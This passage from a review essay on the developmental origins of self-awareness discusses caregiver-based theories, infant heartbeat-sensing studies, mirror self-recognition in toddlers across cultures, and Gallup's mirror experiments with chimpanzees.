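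One objection is that people remain aware of themselves when alone. Langfur answers that a baby's surroundings remind it of the caregiver. In one experiment, three-month-olds saw two puppets together for an hour a day over a week. They still associated the puppets three months later if they had occasionally seen one of them in the meantime. The cot and the curtains could keep an absent caregiver in mind in the same way. From about four months, babies also use the effects of their own actions, such as tearing paper, as a substitute for the caregiver's responses.

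On the learned-correlation view, a baby first discovers itself by producing effects. Langfur thinks producing effects only sustains a self-awareness that a caregiver has already created. This seems hard to test, because every baby old enough to produce an effect like tearing paper has already had a caregiver.

### Feelings that caregivers mirror and regulate

In 1999, Gergely and John Watson, Bahrick's co-author on the leg-video experiment, proposed that babies learn about their bodies and their emotions from different kinds of contingency. In the first months, babies seek out events that are perfectly contingent on their own movements, which leads them to discover their own bodies. At about three months, they come to prefer events that are highly but imperfectly contingent, which draws them towards people. A father, for example, may return most of his baby's smiles but not all, and he sometimes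 smiles unprompted.

Babies then learn about their emotions from caregivers who mirror them. When a baby is upset, its mother may make a sad face, exaggerated in a way that shows she is not sad herself. Gergely and Watson call this "marked" mirroring. Because the mother's display depends on how the baby feels, the baby comes to connect the display with the feeling. Over many repetitions, it forms a second representation of the emotion, which it can call up when the mother is not there. The baby can now register that it is upset, and has some means of controlling the feeling.

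Peter Fonagy and colleagues, whom Langfur quotes, studied mothers comforting eight-month-olds after an injection. The most effective mothers quickly reflected the baby's distress but mixed it with an expression that did not fit, such as a smile or a questioning look. This supports the idea that marked mirroring calms babies, but it does not show that babies learn from it what they are feeling.

A newborn cannot feed itself or keep itself warm, so its hunger, temperature, pain and arousal depend largely on what caregivers do. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and Manos Tsakiris (2017) argue that the baby's brain learns to predict these states from the way feeding, holding and touch change them, and that this could give the baby a feeling that the states are its own. If so, even the bodily self would have a social origin, which Woźniak denies.

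Caregivers alter babies' internal states. *Development of interoception* describes a study in which nine-month-olds' hearts slowed when a caregiver stroked them at about three centimetres a second, the speed that certain nerve fibres in the skin respond to best. There is less evidence that care affects how well children sense these states. *Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior* compared preschoolers living in institutions with other preschoolers. When asked how much their heart rate had changed, 62 per cent of the institutionalised children underestimated the change and 68 per cent of the others overestimated it. The average error was small in both groups, so the institutionalised children were biased in a different direction but not clearly less accurate.

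Southgate considers all these theories valuable but incomplete. They may explain how a baby comes to have feelings of its own, but not how it becomes able to think about itself.

### From a caregiver's gaze to a concept of oneself

Southgate's own account starts with the heartbeat, which is present before the brain develops. The brain can predict a steady heartbeat, and people rarely notice sensations that their brains fully predict. A baby has the added difficulty of receiving vibrations from someone else's heart as well as its own, first in the womb and later in a caregiver's arms.

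When a caregiver then looks the baby in the eye, the direct gaze activates parts of the brain below the cortex that control arousal, and the baby's heart speeds up or slows down. Because its brain did not predict the change, the baby becomes aware of its heartbeat. The cortex also produces a small electrical response to each heartbeat. In adults, this response is larger when they think about themselves or hear their own name, and Southgate suggests that in babies it marks the changed heartbeat as belonging to the body. After many such episodes, the baby associates eye contact with this bodily feeling. In time its brain also learns to predict the change in heart rate, so the baby stops noticing it, but by then eye contact evokes the feeling directly.

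The baby now has a feeling but not yet a concept of itself. To form one, it needs to understand that when people look, they look at something. Babies show some understanding of this by eight months and a robust understanding by the end of their first year. They expect something to be behind a screen if a woman looks there, so when she looks straight at a baby, it should expect her to be looking at something. Southgate proposes that the baby forms a placeholder, a representation that means only "there is something to be found". Because eye contact evokes the bodily feeling at the same moment, she suggests, the baby fills the placeholder with that feeling and so begins to represent itself.

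This first self-concept is minimal and may represent only something that can perceive, and be perceived by others, in the present. The child later adds a past, a future, preferences and beliefs. Southgate expects the timing to depend partly on the brain, especially on connections between the prefrontal cortex and the insula, a region that processes signals from inside the body. In her view, eye contact may have evolved to arouse and to teach, with the self-concept as a by-product.

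Mothers and infants of some other primate species look into each other's eyes, but less often and for shorter periods than humans do. On this account, that difference might explain why few other species, if any, have a human kind of self-concept. Southgate mentions dogs as a possible exception, because they may understand that a human gaze refers to something.

The account is weakest where the baby fills the placeholder. The caregiver's voice and smell are also present during eye contact, so the baby needs some reason to choose the feeling in its chest as the thing being looked at. Southgate suggests that the brain has already marked this feeling as belonging to the body, but hedges with "if indeed". The evidence for such a mark comes mainly from adults, who already have a self-concept that may increase their response to the heartbeat. If a baby's brain does mark heartbeats this way without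 having learned to, an important part of the explanation is innate.

### Can babies sense their own heartbeats?

In *Neurobehavioral evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in early infancy*, Maister, Tang and Tsakiris (2017) showed 29 five-month-olds an animated character that moved either in time with the baby's heartbeat or 10 per cent faster or slower. The babies looked longer when the character was out of time, so they seemed to notice the difference. In *Infants’ interoception is associated with eye contact in dyadic social interactions*, Imafuku, Yoshimoto and Hiraki (2023) found the same preference in six-month-olds who saw both kinds of movement side by side, but the infants' mothers preferred the shape that moved in time.

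Other researchers have had different results. Weijs, Daum and Lenggenhager (2023), in *Cardiac interoception in infants*, showed babies shapes that blinked. The babies looked longer at shapes with beeps than at silent ones, so the method could detect a preference, but they did not look clearly longer or shorter when the blinks matched their heartbeats. Tünte, Hoehl and colleagues (2025), in *Respiratory and cardiac interoceptive sensitivity in the first two years of life*, tested babies at three ages and found a preference for movement in time with the heart. They had predicted the opposite for the older babies.

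| Study | Babies | Age | Looking, in time | Looking, out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maister and colleagues | 29 | 5 months | 4.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Imafuku and colleagues | 25 | 6 months | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Weijs and colleagues | 31 | 5–7 months | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Tünte and colleagues | 53 | 3 months | 6.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Tünte and colleagues | 52 | 9 months | 7.0 s | 5.5 s |
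| Tünte and colleagues | 28 | 18 months | 6.9 s | 6.4 s |

The difference at 18 months could easily be chance, and the evidence at three months is weak. The nine-month-olds did the opposite of the five- and six-month-olds. These groups should have behaved alike if babies simply switched from preferring matches to preferring mismatches as they grew up, as Gergely and Watson's theory might suggest.

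Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Because of a technical error, every baby in Tünte's study saw the trials in the same order, beginning with movement in time with its heart. Babies tend to lose interest as a session goes on, so they could have looked longer at this movement simply because it came first. Donaghy, Lisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy in Infancy* that the out-of-time character in Maister's study was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the heart, so its speed varied more from trial to trial. A baby that liked variety would have looked at that character longer even if it couldn't sense its own heartbeat.

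Donaghy and colleagues recommend triggering every movement by a heartbeat and varying only the delay, so that the speeds are the same. They would use at least three delays, because adults differ in which delay feels simultaneous with their heartbeat. They would count a baby as sensitive to its heartbeat if it reliably distinguishes the delays, whichever it prefers. *Behavioural and physiological evidence for the development of cardiac-exteroceptive integration* found that babies aged three to eight months detected the match between the stimuli and their heartbeat only when the stimuli coincided with the heart's contraction. If that is right, small differences in timing could determine whether an experiment finds an effect.

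Southgate also needs a link between sensing the heart and eye contact, and cites Imafuku's study as evidence. Before or after the heartbeat test, each mother played with her baby for three minutes. Babies with a stronger preference for the out-of-time shape spent more of the play looking at their mothers' faces (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect relation) and more of it in mutual gaze (0.52). But the babies' preference was only weakly related to how much their mothers looked at them (0.24, which could be chance). On Southgate's account, the caregiver's gaze alerts the baby to its heart, so this correlation should be the most important of the three. The mothers looked at their babies 83 per cent of the time on average, which may have left too little variation to reveal a relation.

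Imafuku and colleagues interpret the result the other way around, proposing that babies who sense their hearts better prompt their mothers to smile more, and that the smiles attract the babies' gaze. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they measured everything at one age, so they could not establish cause and effect.

### Remembering other people's things first

If babies begin without a self-concept, they should have no reason to give priority to what concerns them, whereas adults do so all the time. For example, adults remember a list of words better after deciding whether each word describes them.

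Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested whether babies remember what another person has also seen better than what only the babies have seen. The babies watched films in which a woman saw an object move into one hiding place. A curtain then came down in front of her, and only the baby saw the object move to a second hiding place. The object then reappeared from one of the two places. The researchers measured the babies' pupils, which widen when babies are surprised.

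The nine-month-olds' pupils widened by 1.5 per cent on average when the object came out of the place where it really was, and by 0.1 per cent when it came out of the place where the woman had last seen it. They seem to have been surprised to see the object come out of its real location. At 18 months, children no longer made this error. Their pupils widened more for about three-quarters of a second when the object came out of the wrong place, although there was no difference over the full five seconds. In a comparison film where the woman watched the object move both times, the nine-month-olds did not show the same error, but they did not clearly remember the right place either. That makes the finding harder to interpret. Tebbe and colleagues also had too few mirror-test results to tell whether the change between 9 and 18 months was connected with self-recognition.

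Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, examined that connection directly. They gave each of 73 Danish children, aged about 18 months, a box and placed a second box beside it for a puppet called Sven. An experimenter held up 16 handmade toys one at a time, said whether each was for the child or for Sven, and put it in the right box. The children then saw a photograph of each toy next to one of a slightly altered version. A child who looked reliably longer at one of the two must have remembered the toy. The table gives the average share of looking time spent on the original toy, where 50 per cent means no preference.

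| | Child's own toys | Sven's toys |
|---|---|---|
| Children who did not pass the mirror test (37) | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| Children who passed (34) | 52.2% | 47.6% |

The children who did not recognise themselves remembered only Sven's toys, while those who did tended to favour their own. The groups were almost the same age and scored about equally on a test of self-control, so general maturity probably does not explain the difference. The children's use of "me" or their own names made no detectable difference.

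The percentages are close to 50, and some of the evidence is thin. The data were about four times as likely if the pattern of memory differed between the groups as if it did not, which is moderate support. Among the children who passed the mirror test, the advantage for their own toys was weaker still, and they did not reliably remember even those. The researchers had expected the other children to show no advantage for their own toys, but not to do better with Sven's. A second experiment gave clearer results. The 82 German children in it, aged 20 to 40 months, remembered their own toys and not the other character's, and the advantage did not grow with age. Most children of that age in Germany recognise themselves, though here the researchers relied on parents' reports.

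A related study, *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, suggests that having a self-concept makes other people's points of view harder to deal with. Fifty 18-month-olds watched a ball change boxes while a character wasn't looking. Those who recognised themselves in a mirror showed more signs of conflict in their pupil size as they waited to see where the character would reach. The effect appeared when the researchers tracked pupil size from moment to moment, but not when they averaged it over longer periods.

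These experiments support Southgate's claim that something important changes in the second year. They also fit the idea that babies attend to other people's concerns before their own. However, they provide little evidence about what causes the change. A child who had built a self-concept entirely from correlations between commands and sensations would presumably also start to care which toys were its own.

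### Does the baby have to know that it is being looked at?

Critics can argue that the social view is circular in the same way as the learned-correlation view. To learn about itself from a caregiver's gaze, a baby must notice that the gaze is directed at *it*, which seems to require an idea of itself. Southgate acknowledges the problem. Newborns look longer at a face looking straight at them than at one looking away, but she finds little evidence that they understand the gaze as relevant to themselves.

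Langfur relies on evolution to solve the problem. An animal that quickly notices a predator watching it is more likely to survive, and plovers, snakes, lizards and many other animals are sensitive to being watched. He argues that human babies inherit a similar sensitivity and, unlike most animals, welcome the attention. Two-day-olds already prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies, even if their parents are deaf and have probably never spoken to them that way. But a snake can respond to a pair of eyes without any idea that they are looking at it. If babies inherit only this kind of response, it cannot give them the awareness of being attended to that Langfur's argument requires.

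Southgate's answer is better because, on her account, the baby doesn't need to understand the gaze at the start. Seeing eyes that point straight ahead changes the baby's heart rate even if it doesn't know what they are looking at. Months later, it expects the gaze to have a target but doesn't know what the target is. It understands that the gaze is directed at itself only when it connects the target with the feeling that the gaze produces, so it acquires this understanding and the self-concept together.

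A follower of Shoemaker would still ask how the baby knows that the feeling is its own. Southgate's own remarks about the womb weaken the usual reply, that a baby never receives anyone else's sensations. If a young baby confuses its caregiver's heartbeat with its own, it must tell the two apart before it can use either to represent itself. Southgate thinks this becomes easier as the baby spends more time away from the caregiver's body.

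Most of the evidence about caregiving is also correlational. Southgate cites a study in which babies who shared more eye contact with their caregivers at three months were more likely to recognise themselves in a mirror at 18 to 20 months. Parents who look at their babies more may also talk to them more, play more games in front of mirrors or pass on genes that speed up development. To separate these possibilities, researchers could encourage a randomly chosen group of parents to spend more time face to face with their babies, and test all the children a year or more later. They could also measure how strongly each baby's heart responds to eye contact. If Southgate is right, babies with stronger responses should develop a self-concept earlier than others who get as much eye contact.

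Caregiving differs widely between cultures, and face-to-face play is far from dominant everywhere. Southgate predicts that the self-concept should appear later where babies experience less eye contact, and she notes that children in several such places do pass the mirror test later. She also accepts that baby talk and gentle touch can partly substitute for eye contact. That is reasonable, since blind children and children who are mostly carried on someone's back grow up to think about themselves. But it makes her prediction less definite, because if touch is a good substitute, babies who are held all day and seldom looked in the eye need not develop a self-concept later. Southgate expects eye contact to be the most powerful signal, though she knows of no data on whether babies take touch to refer to anything.

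### How this differs from learning by correlation

In Southgate's account, babies also learn from correlations. They discover that eye contact goes together with a change in their heartbeat, and Rescorla and Wagner's rule could describe how the association strengthens. Gergely and Watson's account also relies on contingency, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's relies on the brain learning to predict sensations. In all three accounts, the self is built partly from bodily signals.

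Southgate and Woźniak disagree about which signals matter. In Southgate's account, a caregiver supplies, after birth, the pattern that Woźniak finds missing from internal sensations. But if whatever follows the baby's own commands is self, a heartbeat that quickens because someone else has looked at the baby should count as part of the world. Southgate therefore needs another basis for treating the heartbeat as the baby's own, and uses the brain's response to the heart.

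The larger difference is the expectation that a gaze has a target. A baby can learn that eye contact is followed by a faster heartbeat without expecting the gaze to be about anything. In Southgate's theory, the baby does expect a target, and without this expectation it would have no placeholder to fill. Her theory assumes the expectation and doesn't explain how babies acquire it.

Woźniak also thinks that a child with no human company would lack an abstract idea of itself, which narrows the disagreement. The two sides still make different predictions about children who have company but get little direct attention. Suppose that two groups of babies move and touch themselves equally often, but the adults around one group seldom look at them, talk to them or stroke them. If correlations between commands and sensations are enough for the bodily self, both groups should develop it at about the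 same age. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris would expect the neglected babies to be late in developing even the bodily self. Southgate's theory mainly predicts that they would be late to think about themselves.

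## What makes toddlers recognise themselves in a mirror

Most Western children first show clear signs of a self-concept at about the same age, when they see a mark on their reflection and reach for their own face. Beulah Amsterdam, who adapted this mark test for babies in 1972, watched 88 children aged 3 to 24 months in front of a mirror. From about 6 to 12 months, they treated the reflection as a playmate. In the second year, many became wary of it and turned away. From 14 months, some admired themselves or looked embarrassed, and after 20 months three-quarters did. Between 20 and 24 months, 65 per cent recognised themselves.

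Embarrassment therefore began earlier than recognition usually does. This may be because some children recognise themselves but leave the mark alone. In *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière (1996) gave 18-month-olds either the classic test or an alternative, and found that the classic test misses some children who recognise themselves. Alternatively, toddlers may act coyly towards any face that stares back at them, as the babies Reddy studied did at two or three months.

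*Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition* (1974) applied Amsterdam's checklist of 34 behaviours to videos of 77 babies, and 52 per cent of those aged 19 to 24 months recognised themselves. The babies looked into mirrors with four levels of distortion and reacted to the distorted reflections as they did to the plain one. A distorted reflection looks wrong but still moves with the baby, so the babies may have relied mainly on movement, or may have had too rough an idea of their looks to notice the distortion.

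Either maturation or learning could explain why children's reactions change with age in this way, so experiments that give some children extra practice provide better evidence.

### Practice at finding a buzz on the face

To touch a mark on its nose, a child has to bring its hand to a place it cannot see, a skill babies acquire slowly. In *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face*, Chinn, Noonan and colleagues (2019) followed babies from just under 2 months to 11 months, setting off a small vibration at eight places on each baby's face about every two weeks. The same laboratory, run by Jeffrey Lockman, also put vibrating targets on the heads and arms of 78 infants aged 7 to 21 months. Older infants were better at finding the targets by hand, and infants who looked towards a target were more likely to reach it. They mostly used the hand on the same side for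 a target on the head, and the opposite hand for a target on the arm, since they could not reach it with the hand on that arm.

Many 14-month-olds can reach for a buzzing disc on their forehead, which takes only a sense of their own body, but ignore a red mark that they see there in a mirror. In 2024 Lisa Chinn, Claire Noonan, Katarina Patton and Lockman tested whether practice at reaching for the disc helps children reach for the mark.

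The researchers began when the children were about 14 months old. They stuck small vibrating discs on each child's forehead and cheeks, and the child reached up and touched them. Then they turned the child towards a mirror to watch itself reach. After that they gave the ordinary mark test, which children passed by touching the mark or by saying "me" or their own name. A control group, comparable at the start, spent time with the same mirrors but had no discs. The researchers tested every child once a month until it passed or reached 21 months.

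The children who had practised touching their faces recognised themselves earlier. UT Austin reports an average gain of about two months compared with the age at which children typically start to recognise themselves. The difference from the control group is more informative, because those children also came to the laboratory every month and saw the mirror each time. Monthly testing is also imprecise, since a two-month gain means passing two visits sooner.

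The experiment is good evidence that experience affects when toddlers recognise themselves, because this practice should have made no difference if recognition depended only on some part of the brain maturing. Maturation may still set an earliest age, and practice may help children to pass soon after they reach it.

It is less clear what the children learned. During the training, a child felt a buzz, saw a face with a disc on it and moved its hand to its own face. After enough repetitions, the child might raise its hand just from seeing a spot on that face. It would then pass the mark test by habit, without realising whose face it saw. Such a habit would not teach a child to say "me", but a child could pass without speaking.

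*Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary on the experiment, offers the richer interpretation that the experiment revealed the perceptual and motor foundations of conceptual self-knowledge. Researchers could test this by marking a part of the body that had not been trained, such as the leg. They could also check whether the trained children were early in other ways, such as using "me" or remembering their own toys better than someone else's. A third group could practise with the discs without a mirror. If these children also passed early, the likely reason would be a better map of the face, since they could not have learned a habit of responding to reflections.

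Children who never wear a vibrating disc also pass the test, but touch may still be necessary, because they have all been rubbing their eyes and scratching their noses since birth. Lockman thinks that babies who pull on their toes or tap their fingers are giving themselves the same kind of training. UT Austin's *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance* adds that babies who practise with gentle touches get better at locating them, and that babies who locate touches well are more likely to recognise themselves. The second finding is only a correlation, and a child whose brain matures early might be good at both.

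Time in front of a mirror can also change how a baby's brain responds to faces. *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* (2026) compared infants assigned to two weeks of daily mirror exposure with infants in a control condition. Afterwards, the mirror group showed more activity in the brain areas for movement and touch when they watched someone else's facial actions, but they did not copy those actions any more than before. The mirrors had apparently strengthened a link between seeing facial movements and feeling them, as the learned-correlation view predicts. However, a baby could have such a link and still mistake its reflection for another child.

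### Moving like me and looking like me

A child could recognise their reflection because it moves when they move or because it has their face. In *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, Maria Laura Filippetti and Manos Tsakiris tried to find out which clue matters more to children on the verge of recognising themselves. They showed 26 children aged 18 months a photograph of themselves beside one of another child. Every six seconds, a hand on the screen stroked a cheek in both photographs. An experimenter brushed the child's own cheek at the same time as each stroke for half a minute, and three seconds after each stroke for another half-minute. The children then took the mark test, which 15 of the 26 passed.

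The children who failed looked longer at their own photograph (p = 0.03). Ten of the 11 did so, which would happen about once in 170 times if each child were equally likely to prefer either picture. Those who passed had no clear preference. The timing of the brush strokes made no difference to either group. Filippetti and Tsakiris had expected that the children who failed would look at themselves most when the strokes coincided, because matching sensations should help a child learn which face is its own.

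This result counts against the idea that toddlers learn whose face it is by matching touch with sight, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Only 11 children had failed the mark test, and the researchers excluded 23 others who were more interested in the brush than in the screen. The photographs also did not move. On Woźniak's account, the most important correlation is between a child's commands to move and what it sees, and a child who sits still while someone brushes its cheek is not sending any such commands.

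Children who failed the mark test could already tell their own face from another child's. They seem to have lacked only the realisation that the face was theirs. Even this finding needs replicating, because a longitudinal study by Mark Nielsen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The researchers followed babies from 9 to 24 months and showed them recorded videos of themselves and of another baby. The babies preferred their own face only once they had begun to pass the mark test. Filippetti and Tsakiris suggest that children study their own face while they are still learning it and then lose their particular interest in it. That could be right for photographs, but it doesn't explain why the children in Nielsen's study became interested in their own face just as they began to pass the test.

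### Children who leave the mark alone

Children who fail the mark test probably don't all lack a self-concept, since many outside Europe and North America fail it even at three or four years old. Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged from 18 months to six years, and only two passed. Most of the others stood still and stared at their reflection. The researchers then tested children in several other countries, mostly three- and four-year-olds. The pass rate was 88 per cent in the United States, 77 per cent in rural Canada, 58 per cent in Saint Lucia, 52 per cent in Peru, 51 per cent in Grenada and zero in Fiji.

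A five-year-old can tell you her name and complain that her brother has taken her food, so it is not credible that nearly all the Kenyan children lacked any representation of themselves. Most of them must have failed for some other reason. The Bedouin infants who had never used a mirror passed at the usual age, which counts against unfamiliarity with mirrors as the explanation. The Kenyan children may have thought that the mark was meant to be there and that they should not interfere with something an adult had done.

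In *Social awareness and early self-recognition* (2012), Rochat and colleagues gave 86 children the mark test in one of two settings. In the usual setting, only the child wore a mark. In the other, the experimenter and the child's parent wore one too, so that a mark on the forehead would seem normal. About the same proportion of children passed in both settings, and older children passed more often in both. But children hesitated much more to remove the mark when everyone wore one. They often touched it and left it there, or took it off and quickly stuck it back on.

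So these children cared whether they looked like the people around them, or at least copied them. This fits an explanation HuffPost attributes to Rochat, that babies under two ignore the mark because they don't yet care how they look to others. But the results from the marked room are evidence against the strongest version of that explanation. If children touched a mark only because it made them look odd, fewer should have touched it when everyone had one. What other people wore affected what the children did about the mark, but apparently not whether they noticed that it was on their own face. The Kenyan children may have been different, since they mostly did not touch the mark at all. A toddler who has grown up with different rules about adults may need more than a moment to overcome them.

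Other researchers think culture does affect when children recognise themselves, through the way parents treat babies. In a comparison of three places reviewed by Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, Greek parents spent a lot of time face to face with their babies and played with objects, and their children recognised themselves earliest. Families in Cameroon relied more on body contact, and their children were latest. Costa Rican parents did some of both, and their children came in between. Heidi Keller, Joscha Kärtner and colleagues also compared German mothers with mothers from the Nso, a farming people in Cameroon. The German mothers responded more promptly to what their babies did, and more of their children passed.

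*Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* cites studies finding that, within a culture too, children are more likely to pass the mirror test if their mothers respond promptly to them and imitate them as babies. One explanation is that a responsive mother gives her baby practice at noticing contingencies, which the baby then uses to learn about itself. The social view and the learned-correlation view would then be complementary. Southgate would put more weight on the eye contact. These comparisons can't show which explanation is right, because the parents who respond most also tend to be face to face with their babies.

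The Munich study followed the same children for three years, which gives some idea of what develops first. When the children were nine months old, an experimenter chatted with each child, then froze with a blank face for 30 seconds, and in another phase turned away and ignored them. Children who reacted more strongly to these interruptions were more likely to recognise themselves in a mirror at 24 months. At 12 months, the researchers measured how the children responded to an adult who copied them. This response predicted whether they recognised themselves at four in a video recorded earlier better than any other measure, including the mirror test at two. Attention to other people seems to be associated with having a self-concept later, although sociable children may simply be more willing to cooperate with experimenters at every age.

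Toddlers who are late to recognise themselves in a mirror may not be late to develop a self-concept, which can also be tested without a mirror. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* describes a task in which a toddler has to push a shopping cart to a parent. A blanket is attached to the back of the cart, and the child has to stand on it to reach the handle. To move the cart, the child must realise that its body is in the way. Children usually manage this in the second half of their second year, at about the same age as they pass the mirror test. Ross and colleagues gave both types of test to infants of 15 to 18 months from Scotland, Turkey and Zambia. The Scottish infants did best on the mirror test, but the Zambian infants did best when they had to notice that their body was an obstacle, so the mirror test alone would have made the Zambian infants seem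 behind.

### What a child who passes has understood

Gordon Gallup, who invented the mark test for chimpanzees, argued that an individual that recognises its reflection can make itself the object of its own attention. He thought it could therefore reflect on its own mental states and use them to work out what others are thinking.

On the simplest interpretation, a child who passes the mirror test has only matched the movements it feels to the movements it sees, and uses the mirror to guide its hand, as a driver uses one to reverse into a parking space. The British psychologist Celia Heyes has argued along these lines that using an unusual source of information about one's body does not require a concept of oneself.

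An experiment by Nielsen, Thomas Suddendorf and Virginia Slaughter makes the simplest explanation of mirror self-recognition hard to believe. They seated two-year-olds so that they could see their legs only in a mirror, and marked a leg instead of the face. The children reached for the mark about as readily as they do for one on the face. When the researchers slipped the children's legs into unfamiliar trousers without letting them see, the children mostly failed. Another group passed after seeing the same trousers on their own legs for about 30 seconds before the test.

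In both groups the legs in the mirror moved exactly as the child moved them, so if matching movements were enough, both groups should have succeeded. The children seem to have compared the reflection with an expectation of how they looked, which they could update in half a minute. The result also counts against the idea that the mirror test is only about faces, or about vanity over one's face. Toddlers also do much worse with live video than with a mirror, even though the image on the screen moves in perfect time with them, which again suggests that matching movements are not enough.

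An expectation about one's legs is far from introspection, so several psychologists have taken a middle position, which Kristen-Antonow and colleagues describe. On this view, to pass the mirror test a child must keep two representations in mind at once, the face in the mirror and its idea of itself, and connect them. It does not have to understand that one represents the other, or think about its own thoughts. This position credits the child with more than accounts of behaviour that leave out the self, and with less than Gallup does, but it fits the trousers experiment best. It also helps to explain why three-year-olds have trouble with a delayed video of themselves. Suddendorf found that they had similar trouble when the video showed them a surprising object in the room, so they may know who they are but not yet know how to interpret a recording.

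Rochat and Zahavi criticised the whole debate in 2011. They drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that a mirror disturbs a child by showing it that it has an outward appearance other people can see. In their view, this explains why toddlers often become wary or embarrassed at the age when they start to recognise themselves. A child who had only solved a puzzle about moving images would have no reason to hide its face. They also deny that passing the mirror test marks the beginning of self-consciousness, because a child must already be aware of itself in some way that does not depend on mirrors to discover that the face it sees is its own.

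This is Shoemaker's argument applied to toddlers, and again it doesn't rule out that the child learned whatever acquaintance with itself it already has. The embarrassment is weaker evidence, since Amsterdam saw it in children months younger than most of those who pass. Even so, the trousers experiment suggests that children who pass have at least the beginnings of a self-concept, and the Kenyan results suggest that those who fail may have one too.

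### Did mirrors make our ancestors self-conscious?

In *Mirror-induced origination process of human self-consciousness*, Luo (2026) proposes that our ancestors acquired a concept of themselves because they saw their reflections. Most psychologists think the reverse, that people recognise their reflections because they have a concept of themselves.

The argument rests on a story about an ape-like ancestor at a lake. The animal mistakes its reflection for a stranger and waves its hand to drive it off, and the reflection waves back. After many repetitions, the animal feels as if it were moving the reflected hand as well as its own, and it takes the image to be its own body. Next it realises that its body, like the image, is an object that others can see. From then on it is no longer governed entirely by its body's instincts, and it thinks, "This is 'I'!" Later it compares itself with companions,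 one of whom can spot fish but not catch them. It wonders what else it can do, and finally who it is. Luo divides this story into eight stages and writes each as a formula.

Luo uses the rubber hand illusion to explain how the animal could mistake an image for its body. Strokes on a rubber hand can make people feel that it belongs to them, so a reflection that moves in time with the viewer might do the same. This is the most plausible part of the proposal. Filippetti and Tsakiris describe a similar illusion in which adults watch another person's face while someone strokes both faces at the same time. Afterwards, the adults judge that the other face looks slightly more like their own. So a reflection can affect how the viewer sees itself even though it faces the viewer.

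But the adults in these experiments are already self-conscious. Luo also cites recordings from monkeys in which brain cells came to respond to a false arm much as they respond to the real one. Monkeys therefore seem to have the mechanism, yet they do not recognise themselves in mirrors without special training. If the mechanism were enough, animals that see their reflections in still water should learn to recognise themselves too.

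Luo decides what the animal thinks at each step of the lakeside story, so the story cannot verify the hypothesis, although Luo believes it can. Luo's only explanation of how an animal with no idea of itself could have the crucial thought, "This is 'I'", is that the brain's subjectivity is no longer restricted. The formulas do not help, since they contain no measurable quantities and mostly restate the stages in symbols. In the last stages, the animal learns about itself by comparing its abilities with those of its companions, which it could do just as well away from the lake.

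Another problem is that an animal's young would not inherit this insight, just as the children of people who learn to read are not born literate. Either every generation had to repeat the experience, or natural selection favoured brains that did not need it, like those of the Bedouin infants. If selection was responsible, the lake at most triggered it, and whatever advantage those brains had would explain human self-consciousness.

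Luo's best experimental support is a study in which rhesus monkeys learned to pass the mark test after long training in front of a mirror, which shows that an animal can acquire the behaviour through experience. Luo concedes that it is unclear how a trained monkey's recognition of its face relates to having a mental self. The same doubt applies to the toddlers who practised with vibrating discs.

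## Mirror recognition in young and trained animals

Experiments on animals can go further than those on toddlers, because researchers can be certain that a chimpanzee has never seen a mirror and can try to teach self-recognition to a species that doesn't normally show it. If self-consciousness comes from learned correlations, animals should recognise themselves only after suitable experience, and the right training should help those that otherwise fail.

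### What chimpanzees learn in ten days

Gordon Gallup first tried the mark test on young chimpanzees born in the wild. As Gallup describes in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, each spent ten days in a small cage facing a full-length mirror, in an otherwise empty room. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would toward a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they did this much less and began to use the mirror to look at themselves. They picked food from between their teeth, groomed places they could not see directly, blew bubbles and made faces.

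Gallup then anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure it had no smell or feel. *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (Epstein and Koerner, 1986) reports that observers saw only one touch to a mark among the four animals in half an hour without the mirror. In half an hour with it, each chimpanzee touched the marks between four and ten times, and some then inspected their fingers. Two other chimpanzees, who had never seen a mirror, did not touch their marks.

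Gallup concluded that the first group had learned to recognise themselves during the ten days, but he did not think they had acquired a self-concept in that time. He thought a mirror only lets a chimpanzee connect an image with what it already knows about itself. Rochat and Zahavi later made a similar argument about toddlers.

Robert Epstein and Jon Koerner explain the same behaviour without a self-concept. A chimpanzee will eventually clean its teeth while it happens to be looking at the mirror, and will see its hand move as it feels the food come loose. Movements guided by the image dislodge more food, so the chimpanzee comes to rely on the image. Epstein and Koerner regard the self-concept as a mere label for such behaviour. They compare using it as an explanation to saying that a liquid flows slowly because it is viscous.

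Monkeys are evidence against the view that time in front of a mirror is enough for self-recognition. Gallup gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it still failed to recognise itself. Yet monkeys can learn how mirrors work, and turn round to the real thing when they see food or a person in one. They also notice whether an image moves when they do. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* reports that capuchin monkeys clearly distinguished live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, but showed no explicit signs of recognising themselves.

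Gallup took this to mean that monkeys lack a good enough self-concept. Epstein and Koerner suggest instead that monkeys move too fast to notice how the image guides their hands, or that they never stop treating the image as a rival. If either explanation is right, training should help them.

### Chimpanzees reared alone

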